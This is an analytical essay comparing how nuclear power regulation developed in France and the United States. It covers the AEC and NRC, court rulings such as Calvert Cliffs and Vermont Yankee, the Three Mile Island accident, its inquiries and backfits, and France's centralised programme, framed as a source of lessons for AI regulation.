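# How national institutions shape regulation after a technology accident: nuclear power in France and the United States, and what it suggests for AI

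## How France and the United States built and contested reactors before 1979

Nuclear power came to supply more than 75% of electricity in France but never much more than 20% in the United States. Both countries began building power reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, and from 1969 France licensed its designs from American companies. Both publics then followed the same accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). American companies stopped ordering plants, while France went on building. Governments that now have to think about AI accidents have few better-documented examples of one technology developing so differently in two rich democracies.

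Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, give these shares of electricity and find the gap puzzling because opposition to reactors was strong in both countries. They argue that American institutions allowed opponents to take part in decisions about reactors, while French institutions excluded them. This explains much of the difference before 1979, but not all of it.

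An accident is *salient* if most of the public hears of it and officials have to answer for it, however much or little harm it did. Its *regulatory aftermath* is what then changes in rules, agencies, court cases, investment and public trust. A salient accident is often a *focusing event*, a sudden, widely known event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The effect of this new attention depends partly on *access points*, the hearings, courts, legislatures and agency procedures through which outsiders can challenge or delay a decision. It also depends on *expert authority*, the acceptance of a body's technical judgement as settling a public question.

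In a nuclear power reactor, uranium atoms in the fuel core split and release heat, which makes steam that turns a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting quickly, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, so water has to keep flowing over the core even after a shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails, the core can overheat and melt, which is called a core meltdown. Three barriers separate the fuel from the environment: the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel that holds the core, and a containment building around the reactor.

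American regulators at first relied on the containment building as an independent last defence that would hold even if the core melted. That assumption failed as reactors grew larger. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the American regulator's official history, describes how a task force concluded in 1967 that molten fuel could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended on preventing meltdowns, and therefore on cooling systems that nobody had tested at full size.

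### One American agency with two jobs

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly devoted mainly to weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the business and also made the AEC responsible for encouraging a nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards, two jobs that conflicted. The act was motivated more by fear of falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain than by any shortage of electricity. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, worried that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

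The AEC licensed plants in two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC granted if there was "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. The design did not have to be final. Once the plant was complete, the utility applied for a licence to load fuel and operate it. The AEC chose this arrangement so that construction could start while its staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, worked through the open safety questions. As a result, a utility had spent most of the money for a plant before it knew whether it could operate it.

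The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip at a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the governor of Michigan the committee's report, and in August it voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit.

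The affair angered the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the single congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. The committee supported nuclear power and usually complained that the AEC was building too slowly. Two of its members had just proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. But its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, wanted to open up the licensing process, and he had leverage over the industry.

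Private insurers in the United States would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a bad accident could cost more. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant it was already building if Congress did nothing. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government cover and limited the companies' liability to the combined $560 million. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson picked the government's figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage.

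Delmas and Heiman regard the act as the first and strongest sign of the government's commitment to the industry. Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical*, a study of how engineers came to describe nuclear disasters as merely hypothetical, quotes the sociologist Sezin Topçu's harsher view that the act was a way to "organise the irresponsibility". Goumri adds that the Paris convention of 1960 brought limited liability to Europe. Limited liability therefore cannot explain much of the later difference between the two countries.

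Anderson attached licensing reforms to the insurance bill, and these less noticed provisions matter more here. They gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. The act gave investors their best protection, but it also opened the licensing process to opponents, who later used it against those investors.

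For some years few people in the United States contested reactors, although in 1963 and 1964 protests helped to stop plants planned for the middle of New York City and for Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault. Meanwhile, the industry boomed. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it but create a market. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new orders were for plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the industry had experience operating plants of only up to about 200 megawatts.

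Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. This happened before the major environmental lawsuits, which is a reason to be cautious about industry accounts that blame the courts for American delays.

The AEC was also losing its authority as an expert. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. When they let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water, about 90% of that water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, whose core is 144 inches long, so the result proved little about actual plants, but it cast doubt on the calculations behind them.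 The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it looked for a quick answer. Its job of promoting the nuclear industry gave it an added reason to hide them.

By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. The Joint Committee's staff had considered such a split after the Detroit affair and advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would have struggled to find qualified people. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). On 19 January 1975, the NRC took over licensing and safety, and a separate research administration took over development.

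Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. By then more than a dozen House and Senate committees had some authority over nuclear policy, and a proposal to put the House's share of that authority in one energy committee failed. Utilities that had once needed the support of a single friendly committee now had to deal with many, and opponents who failed to persuade one committee could try another.

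### How the courts opened

The statute that brought judges into reactor licensing does not mention reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, requires every federal agency to prepare a "detailed statement" of the environmental costs of a major action and of the alternatives to it. The AEC had always maintained that it had no power to consider environmental harm other than radiation. It took eleven months to write its rules under the new act, and the rules did as little as possible:

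- Its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them.
- Nobody could raise non-radiological questions at all in hearings announced before March 1971.
- If another agency certified that a plant met, say, a water-quality standard, the AEC would look no further.
- Plants already under construction could carry on to the original plans until they applied for an operating licence.

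Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed most decisions of this kind. The court ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) and said the AEC's reading of the hearing requirement "makes a mockery of the Act".

The court distinguished between the result of an agency's decision and the procedure behind it. Judges probably could not overturn a licence because they would have weighed the need for electricity against harm to fish differently, unless the agency's balance was arbitrary or plainly gave the environment too little weight. But the agency had a strict duty to do this weighing for each plant and at every important stage, and courts had to send a decision back if it had not. Opponents could therefore challenge a licence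 by showing that the agency had skipped a required step, without proving that the plant was dangerous.

The judges expected a "flood of new litigation" over environmental law. Lawyers saw at once that the ruling applied well beyond reactors, and *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971) treated it as notice to all federal agencies. The magazine Resources (1971) explained that the AEC's immediate task was to work out the ordinary environmental effects of each plant seeking a permit or licence.

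Pending cases also had to go back for environmental review. One was a utility's January 1969 application for two reactors at Midland, Michigan. The appeals court ruled on the last day of Midland's first round of hearings. The AEC then revised its regulations, demanded a lengthy environmental report from the company and drafted an impact statement. A coalition of local groups responded to the draft with 119 objections.

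Delmas and Heiman count six formal access points in American licensing and construction by the second half of the 1970s. Anyone who had taken part in a hearing could later sue, claiming that the NRC had ignored them. Suits against the NRC, including those still pending from earlier years, rose from 15 in 1975, the agency's first year, to 50 in 1978. These counts are better evidence of a growing caseload than of a growing rate of new suits. Over the same period, the cumulative number of new and proposed rules rose from 20 to 187. Delmas and Heiman still describe a plausible spiral, in which the NRC wrote more rules to protect itself from lawsuits and each rule gave opponents new grounds to sue.

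Delays cost utilities money even when the opponents lost, because a utility that borrows to build a plant pays interest on the loan but earns nothing from the plant until it runs. American utilities were also borrowing more than before. They financed 42% of their investment from their own earnings in 1965, but less than 25% in 1972.

The states were part of the reason. State utility commissions set electricity prices in proceedings that the public had a right to attend, and from 1969 they granted only about 60% of the increases that companies asked for. Under the 1954 act, they were also the first to judge whether a state needed a new plant. A commission could decide afterwards that a plant had been a mistake and refuse to let the company charge customers for it. Louisiana's commission did this with a $1.4 billion investment in the River Bend reactor, on which work had restarted in February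 1979.

In April 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the appeals court in a case that joined the Midland dispute to one over the Vermont Yankee plant. In the Vermont case, the AEC had written a general rule on how to count the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and storing waste. It had taken written and oral statements but allowed no cross-examination, and the appeals court struck the rule down because it considered this procedure inadequate. In the Midland case, the appeals court had faulted the AEC for issuing the permit without studying energy conservation as an alternative. It also wanted the safety report returned to the advisory committee for an explanation that a layman could follow.

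In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Rehnquist (1978) wrote for all seven justices who took part and reversed every one of these holdings. He wrote that courts could hold an agency to the procedures in the statutes but, except in extremely rare cases, could not add others. If they did, he reasoned, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial before every rule. He allowed that the country's choice to build reactors might turn out badly, but held that the choice belonged to Congress and the states.

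The decision was narrower than its tone suggests. Agencies still had to take every step the environmental statute required, so the main lesson of Calvert Cliffs still applied. The Court also sent the waste rule back for the appeals court to decide whether the evidence supported it. Leaving the choice partly to the states was little comfort to the industry, since 24 states had joined a brief asking the Court to uphold the appeals court's ruling.

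### The French programme

Three bodies dominated French nuclear policy. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), founded in 1945, did the research and promoted the technology, much as the AEC did. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, ordered and ran the plants. From 1955 an advisory committee called PEON (from the French for "production of electricity of nuclear origin") brought the two together with government officials and manufacturers and set targets for reactor orders. France had one utility and, from 1975, one reactor builder, Framatome, while the United States had more than 50 utilities with nuclear projects, four competing reactor makers and a different design for almost every customer.

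Safety review developed inside the CEA. Goumri describes a subcommittee on reactor safety, modelled on American and British ones, whose task was to advise the government on avoiding accidents without hampering nuclear development. The CEA therefore had the same conflict of interest as the AEC. In the 1970s France created an administrative authority to control nuclear plants, but it relied on the CEA's experts for technical analysis. France had no public dispute like the one over the Detroit reactor to force a fuller separation of safety review from the CEA.

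France made decisions about its reactors quickly. In 1969 President Georges Pompidou dropped the French gas-cooled design in favour of American water-cooled reactors, which Framatome built under a licence from Westinghouse. In March 1974, with oil prices rising sharply, the government decided to accelerate the programme and launched 18 reactors of 900 megawatts each within two years. The National Assembly did not debate the programme until May 1975, after spending had begun, and then only perfunctorily. The executive could act by decree, and party discipline made a revolt in parliament unlikely.

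Most of the officials and managers who ran the French nuclear programme had come through the same few schools. They belonged to the *Grands Corps*, elite bodies of state engineers and administrators that recruited from the École Polytechnique and the national school of administration and staffed the ministries, EDF and the CEA. They saw themselves as acting for the general interest, over the objections of particular groups if necessary. Their authority as experts was mainly within the state. Ministers and fellow officials accepted the engineers' judgement as final, and the programme did not need the public to accept it too.

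A French citizen could formally object to a reactor only at a public inquiry, which usually took place before EDF had applied for a licence. The central government's local representative collected written comments and passed on a recommendation, and the government never refused a licence. Critics had no hearing at which to speak, ask questions or demand documents, and the CEA did not have to publish its safety studies. Because the inquiry came so early, EDF could also gauge opposition at several sites and choose the one where it was weakest.

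Opponents went to court and won twice. Administrative courts suspended construction at Flamanville, on the Normandy coast, because of licensing irregularities, and at Belleville, on the Loire, because the environmental report was inadequate. The only appeal was to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which lifted both suspensions within three to six months. The lower courts had found the same kind of procedural fault that halted American projects, so Delmas and Heiman's conclusion that the French judiciary had no influence is a little too strong for them. But the Conseil d'État was unwilling to let such a fault hold up a national programme. It was itself one of the Grands Corps, and French law had since 1790 forbidden ordinary judges to interfere with the administration.

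### Protest in both countries

French support for nuclear power fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978. In the United States, 45% of those polled opposed building plants near their homes by 1978. The polls asked different questions, so they do not show which public was more opposed. But the sociologist James Jasper, writing in the magazine Resources, judged that French opinion in the mid-1970s was even more anti-nuclear than American opinion.

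The French antinuclear movement had local defence committees, a group of scientists who published on the dangers of reactors, and the sympathy of a large trade union, the CFDT. When protesters began to occupy construction sites in 1977, riot police removed them. The worst violence came that year at Creys-Malville, where thousands marched against Super-Phénix, a large fast breeder reactor. One protester died and about 100 people were injured, but the government went on with the project.

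The American consumer advocate Ralph Nader called nuclear power "this country's technological Vietnam". American opponents had less need than French ones to occupy sites, because groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Union of Concerned Scientists could pursue the issue through hearings, state referendums and lawsuits against the regulator.

A comparison with West Germany supports the idea that these channels mattered. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied the French and German movements, wrote in Resources that French protest was as widespread and intense as elsewhere, but that protesters could not reach policymakers through courts, parties or local governments. West Germany also imported most of its energy (58%, against 75% in France), and it had its own nuclear industry and a government that promoted reactors. But its courts were open to environmental groups, and they imposed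 what amounted to a moratorium until the country solved its waste problem.

Access to the political process gave opponents a chance to delay or stop a reactor, but the outcome still depended on who used that access and how people voted. In Sweden, the nuclear issue helped to bring down the government at the 1976 election, but the new coalition approved another plant soon after taking office. In Austria, voters blocked a finished plant in a 1978 referendum by about one percentage point.

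### The American decline before any famous accident

American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants through 1974 and only 15 afterwards, with none after 1977 by Delmas and Heiman's count. Between 1970 and 1989 they cancelled 134 units after spending more than $15 billion on them. The industry had therefore stopped growing before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and *Vermont Yankee* had come too late to revive it.

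It is less clear when the decline began, and the date matters for the argument about institutions. Delmas and Heiman put it at around 1971, the year of *Calvert Cliffs*, while Jasper puts it at 1974, just after the oil crisis. The order figures support Jasper's date. Utilities had ordered only about 90 plants by the end of 1968, and they ordered roughly 140 more from 1969 to 1974, a pace at least as fast as during the boom. The lawsuits did not deter utilities at once, so if they hurt the industry, they probably did so slowly, by making construction longer and costlier. Rising costs and weakening demand for electricity were also turning utilities against new plants at the time.

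Construction times fit that reading. Between 1954 and 1979 the average time from order to commercial operation grew from just over three years to almost thirteen in the United States, and from two years to six in France. By early 1979 the 18 reactors that France had decided on in 1974 were under way. France cancelled only two reactors in these years, both at Saint-Laurent on the Loire, and it did so because EDF had settled on a single design.

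## Three Mile Island, 1979: one accident, two national responses

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose in the pipes that cooled the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

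The operators did not realise that they were losing water. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer, a connected tank, where the water was high. They feared that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. The water in the vessel fell and the core overheated.

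About half of the core melted, though nobody knew it at the time. Engineers first lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982 but didn't find strong evidence of melted fuel until 1985. Walker (2004) concludes in *Three Mile Island* that the governor would have ordered a full evacuation if officials had understood the condition of the core.

The AEC's task force had feared in 1967 that molten fuel could breach a containment building, but at Three Mile Island it did not. The core held an estimated 64 million curies of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, and less than 20 curies escaped. The two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Researchers at the University of North Carolina argued in 1997 that the releases had been larger than reported and had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. But a team at the University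 of Pittsburgh, which followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, found no consistent evidence of extra deaths.

Even so, the accident drew intense public attention. Twelve days earlier *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown at a Californian plant, had opened in more than 600 American cinemas. Then officials contradicted one another for five days. On Thursday the public heard that the danger to people off the site was over. On Friday the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave, and about 144,000 people left the area. Over the weekend the NRC worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. By Monday its experts had agreed that it could not, because the bubble contained no free oxygen. Harold Denton, the NRC official in charge at the site, told reporters only that his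 concern was "diminishing" and did not mention the agency's mistaken calculations.

Much of this confusion became public because congressional committees demanded transcripts of the NRC's closed meetings, and one congressman's staff gave them to reporters. In them, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Walker thinks the press caricatured officials who were mostly trying to be honest without causing a panic, but the transcripts damaged the NRC's expert authority. Local residents' approval of the way the government had managed the accident fell from 69% in April 1979 to 32% by March 1980, after the release of the transcripts and two damning inquiries.

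National opinion moved less. A New York Times–CBS poll found that 46% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants a week after the accident, down from 69% in July 1977, while disapproval rose from 21% to 41%. Some of that change may have come before the accident, since the two readings were almost two years apart. In Harris polls, support slipped only from 57% to 52% between October 1978 and April 1979. Gallup found that 65% opposed closing the plants already running.

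### Two inquiries and a pause

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. The operators had shallow training, and they could not tell apart the many alarms in the control room.

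The commission also found that a similar sequence of events had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak by closing a second valve. Neither Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, nor the NRC gave other plants an effective warning. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, found that all three major nuclear accidents had precursors, often at another plant or in another country.

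The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, at a cost of about $3 million. Although more than 50 of the inquiry's staff came from the agency, Rogovin's group reported in January 1980 that the NRC was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

Both inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter's advisers objected that this would make safety decisions more political and that key members of Congress did not support it. Carter removed Hendrie as chairman and proposed stronger powers for the post, but kept the commission. A proposal for the Kemeny Commission to call for a moratorium on new construction permits had narrowly failed to win a majority.

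In the meantime the NRC had stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. Carter supported this "pause" but asked the agency to end it within six months. The NRC began to license low-power testing again in February 1980 and full operation that August, and over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 more reactors. The accident did not stop the American programme outright. Utilities finished many of the plants under construction, abandoned others, and ordered no new ones, as they had already stopped ordering before the accident.

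### What plants had to change

The NRC's own engineers produced the detailed reforms. A task force under Roger Mattson, an NRC official, made its first recommendations within three months, and the agency published a full action plan in May 1980. In November it issued *NUREG-0737*, which listed the parts of the plan that utilities had to carry out and the deadlines. Plants had to install a reliable indicator of the relief valve's position and instruments to warn operators that the core was losing cooling. Each shift had to include an adviser with engineering training. Utilities also had to review the design of their control rooms and set up emergency centres.

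Most of these requirements were *backfits*, safety changes that a regulator orders for plants already built or under construction. A backfit costs more than the same feature in a new design because workers may have to tear out finished parts, and the utility pays interest during the work. Industry leaders warned that a hasty "big shopping list" could kill nuclear power. By early 1985, utilities had cancelled 28 more plants, some of them nearly complete. Walker attributes the cancellations to falling demand for electricity, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and, in some cases, very poor construction.

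Running a plant also became more expensive. Delmas and Heiman cite an analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, which found that operating and maintenance costs rose by 80% after inflation between 1981 and 1988 and that the average plant's staff doubled. The institute attributed 30% to 60% of these costs to NRC requirements. This estimate comes from the industry and covers all NRC requirements, including those unrelated to the accident. In return, utilities got more use out of their plants. American reactors produced power 50% to 60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later.

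The NRC also changed its own work. It put direct telephone lines into every plant, opened an office to look for patterns in minor incidents, and stationed more inspectors permanently at reactors. Its power to punish remained small. It cited Three Mile Island's operator, Metropolitan Edison, for 148 violations that would have brought a fine of $725,000, but the law capped the fine at $155,000.

### Emergency planning and Shoreham

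New rules on emergency planning gave opponents a new access point. Nobody in Pennsylvania had been ready for a large evacuation, so the NRC began writing the rules in July 1979. It eventually required plans to protect people within about ten miles of a plant from direct exposure to radiation, and to deal with contaminated food within about fifty miles. But only state and local governments could order an evacuation, direct the police and open shelters, and the NRC could not make them write a plan.

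The industry and many members of Congress saw the danger that, if a plant could not run without an approved emergency plan, a state or county could block it by refusing to write one. Supporters of nuclear power proposed to let the NRC write plans for governments that refused, but the Senate narrowly rejected the idea three times in July 1979 as an intrusion on the states. In August 1980 the NRC issued the rule requiring approved plans anyway. It acknowledged that local officials might use the rule against reactors, but expected them to cooperate.

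The Long Island Lighting Company had almost finished its Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island's north shore, when Suffolk County concluded in February 1983 that no plan could evacuate people safely along the island's few main roads. The county refused to take part in emergency planning, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the refusal. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, and the county and state challenged that plan before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and in court.

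In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could approve a utility's plan on the assumption that local officials would do their best in a real emergency. In April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full operating licence. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and had run only in low-power tests.

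The county never had a legal veto, but it could delay the plant's opening. That was enough against a company that was paying interest on a finished plant and needed the state's permission to raise its prices. The same tactic failed at Seabrook in New Hampshire. Massachusetts, whose border lies within ten miles of that plant, also refused to help with emergency planning, but the NRC licensed the plant in 1990. The delay still hurt Seabrook's main owner, which had gone bankrupt two years earlier. The Three Mile Island accident had given local governments far from Pennsylvania a new way to fight reactors, while French local authorities gained nothing similar.

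### How the industry inspects itself

The utilities also acted on their own, because their chief executives realised that a serious accident at any plant could ruin every utility, even those that ran their reactors well. Within two weeks they had formed a committee, and in January 1980 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200. The Kemeny Commission had asked for something similar. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, the commission wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence and operators to train at accredited institutions.

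Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and discusses the problems with the managers. INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the member companies, so the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues who know about the poor rating and whose own businesses are at risk. One scholar whom Walker quotes called this "management by embarrassment".

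Utilities also face financial pressure, because the mutual company that they own together and that insures their plants requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Blandford and May point out that insurers and lenders should have considerable leverage over nuclear companies, because so much of a plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. They admire how INPO keeps its ratings private but makes lessons about operating procedures public, so managers can be frank and other plants can learn from their mistakes.

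The best-known test came in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the NRC discovered that operators regularly slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, which INPO had no power to do. But INPO pressed the company's board until it replaced its chief executive and senior operating managers, and a regulator could not easily have forced the chief executive out.

INPO's founders wanted safer plants, but they also wanted to keep the NRC out of their management. Emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell markedly from the mid-1980s, but the NRC's new requirements took effect over the same years, so it is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself. Blandford and May regard a strong and independent regulator as necessary in any case, and the Peach Bottom affair supports their view.

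### States, juries and the Supreme Court

Opponents also kept using the courts, and within nine months in 1983 and 1984 the Supreme Court decided three cases that limited what they could achieve there.

The first concerned the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident and which the NRC had ordered to stay closed. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the NRC could not let it restart without studying the psychological harm to people nearby. The D.C. Circuit agreed in January 1982, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and that distress caused by the mere risk of an accident is too remote. The Court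 had rebuked the D.C. Circuit in *Vermont Yankee* for similarly reading into the law a duty that Congress had not put there.

The reactor did not restart until October 1985. The lawsuit and the company's conduct both contributed to the delay. Supervisors had cheated in their licensing examinations, and Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests carried out before the accident.

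The day after the PANE decision, the Court ruled in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. A 1976 California law banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Court agreed but upheld the ban because California had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal method, waste might pile up and force expensive shutdowns. States could therefore refuse new reactors for economic reasons. Delmas and Heiman report that six states adopted moratoria and that about half of the states claimed some authority over where reactors could go.

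*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, decided in January 1984, concerned private claims for damages. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974 and died in a car crash soon afterwards. In May 1979, less than two months after Three Mile Island, a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only the federal regulator could punish it for unsafe practices. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal regulation did not prevent a state from allowing such damages, so a nuclear company that followed NRC rules could still be sued for them.

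The Court had ruled out one use of federal environmental law, but it left the states and their juries with considerable power. The states' control over prices may have mattered most. Louisiana, for example, rejected the $1.4 billion investment in the River Bend reactor. Its owner, Gulf States Utilities, had suspended work in 1977 and restarted it a month before the accident. The state commission later decided that a plant burning lignite, a low-grade coal, would have been cheaper, and that proper forecasting would have shown this. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

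Delmas and Heiman see this as a serious blow to *credible commitment*, a government's ability to convince investors that it will not change the rules after they have spent their money. They stress one justification for the decision, that a utility could be considered imprudent if its choice turned out badly, even if it had used reasonable judgement. That standard would frighten investors. But the commission also faulted the company's planning, which is an ordinary reason to make shareholders pay for a mistake instead of customers. River Bend is therefore better evidence that investors faced a large risk than that the state broke a promise.

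### Lawsuits and rules before and after the accident

If the accident had transformed American regulation, the numbers of lawsuits and rules should have changed abruptly in 1979. Delmas and Heiman took both counts from the NRC's annual reports. Their rule count is cumulative, so the last column gives the difference from the year before.

| Year | Suits against the NRC | Rules, cumulative | Rules added in the year |
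|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 15 | 20 | – |
| 1976 | 34 | 62 | 42 |
| 1977 | 41 | 127 | 65 |
| 1978 | 50 | 187 | 60 |
| 1979 | 57 | 240 | 53 |
| 1980 | 59 | 312 | 72 |
| 1981 | 70 | 392 | 80 |
| 1982 | 83 | 474 | 82 |
| 1983 | 21 | 535 | 61 |

The accident seems to have sped up rule-making moderately and to have had little immediate effect on litigation, which was already growing quickly. The NRC added an average of 56 rules a year from 1976 to 1978 and 78 a year from 1980 to 1982, an increase of about 40%. Suits more than tripled in the three years before the accident, then rose by another two-thirds over the next four. They hardly grew in 1980, the first full year after the accident.

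Both columns are rough measures. The first includes pending cases, so it can rise because courts are slow. The drop from 83 to 21 in 1983 is also suspicious. The Supreme Court's decisions that year may have discouraged new suits, but they would not have cleared most of the existing ones in a few months. A change in how the NRC counted cases is at least as likely a cause, and Delmas and Heiman do not explain the drop.

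The second column includes rules that the NRC only proposed. Delmas and Heiman reasonably count these because companies had to spend money analysing them. But the column doesn't measure how much each rule cost, so the emergency-planning rule counts the same as a minor amendment. The NRC also imposed many of the requirements in NUREG-0737 through letters and orders to individual utilities, which a count of rules can miss. The regulatory aftermath was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, but the table is still evidence against the idea that Three Mile Island created the American conflict over reactors.

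### France keeps building

In France, by contrast, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced about a week after the accident that the country would build nuclear plants faster, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. The magazine mentions this only in passing and is not always reliable, since Delmas and Heiman's figures contradict its claim that French plants avoided interest costs. But Goumri, who used the archives of the French safety institute, also found that neither the government nor the CEA considered slowing down. Oil prices were rising sharply again in 1979, which gave both another reason to continue.

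French authorities told the public that their reactors and operators were different enough to rule out such an accident, but in private they were less sure. The CEA and the safety service at the Ministry of Industry sent experts to the United States to find out what had happened. A standing group of advisers then concluded that the accident did not call French safety principles into question, though it drew attention to operators and crisis management. At a meeting of the CEA's directors in May 1979, the military division said that the accident had defeated the whole idea of designing a plant around a reference accident. The head of the CEA disagreed, and the official position became that nothing fundamental had to change.

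The military division had a point, because French engineers, like American ones, designed reactors to survive a fixed list of accidents and treated anything worse as too unlikely to plan for. Framatome and other manufacturers defended this approach in 1975, telling the CEA's safety experts that accidents beyond the list should not influence the design. Before 1979, EDF also refused to support research on how fuel would behave in such accidents. Three Mile Island was one of them, since several failures combined in a way that no list included.

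EDF and the safety experts made more changes than the official position implied. EDF wrote emergency procedures for the complete loss of systems, such as the power supply, that designers had expected always to have a working backup. It wrote others for the period after a core had begun to melt. It also began to develop instructions for operators to respond to the reactor's condition, such as its temperature and water level, without first working out what had broken. American utilities made a similar change because the operators at Three Mile Island had made the wrong diagnosis.

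One French measure went further than anything the NRC required. If a core melts, steam and gas can slowly raise the pressure inside the containment building until the building fails. EDF fitted its water-cooled reactors with a pipe so that operators could release the pressure through a large bed of sand, which would trap most of the radioactive particles. This *filtered venting* was useful only in a type of accident that, until recently, reactors did not have to be designed for under French doctrine.

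EDF, the safety service and the CEA's experts settled these changes among themselves. No outsider could demand a hearing on them or sue on the grounds that they were inadequate. Because France had one operator and a few standard designs, a single decision could apply to dozens of reactors. Officials could also adopt an expensive precaution without giving opponents a new ground for a lawsuit. But the public had to take the experts' word that they had done enough.

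French officials defended this arrangement abroad too. The CEA and the Ministry of Industry opposed a proposal for an international body to harmonise safety practices because they feared the body would impose a moratorium on new plants. The head of the CEA publicly criticised the American and West German delegations to the 1979 G7 summit in Tokyo for wanting more international regulation.

### What the French public thought

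In polls reported by the magazine Resources, 97% of French people had heard of the accident and 76% thought it serious or catastrophic. Only 13% believed that France was immune from such an accident, so the official reassurance had convinced very few. Yet opposition to nuclear power did not rise. If anything, it fell slightly, continuing a decline that, according to Resources, began in 1977.

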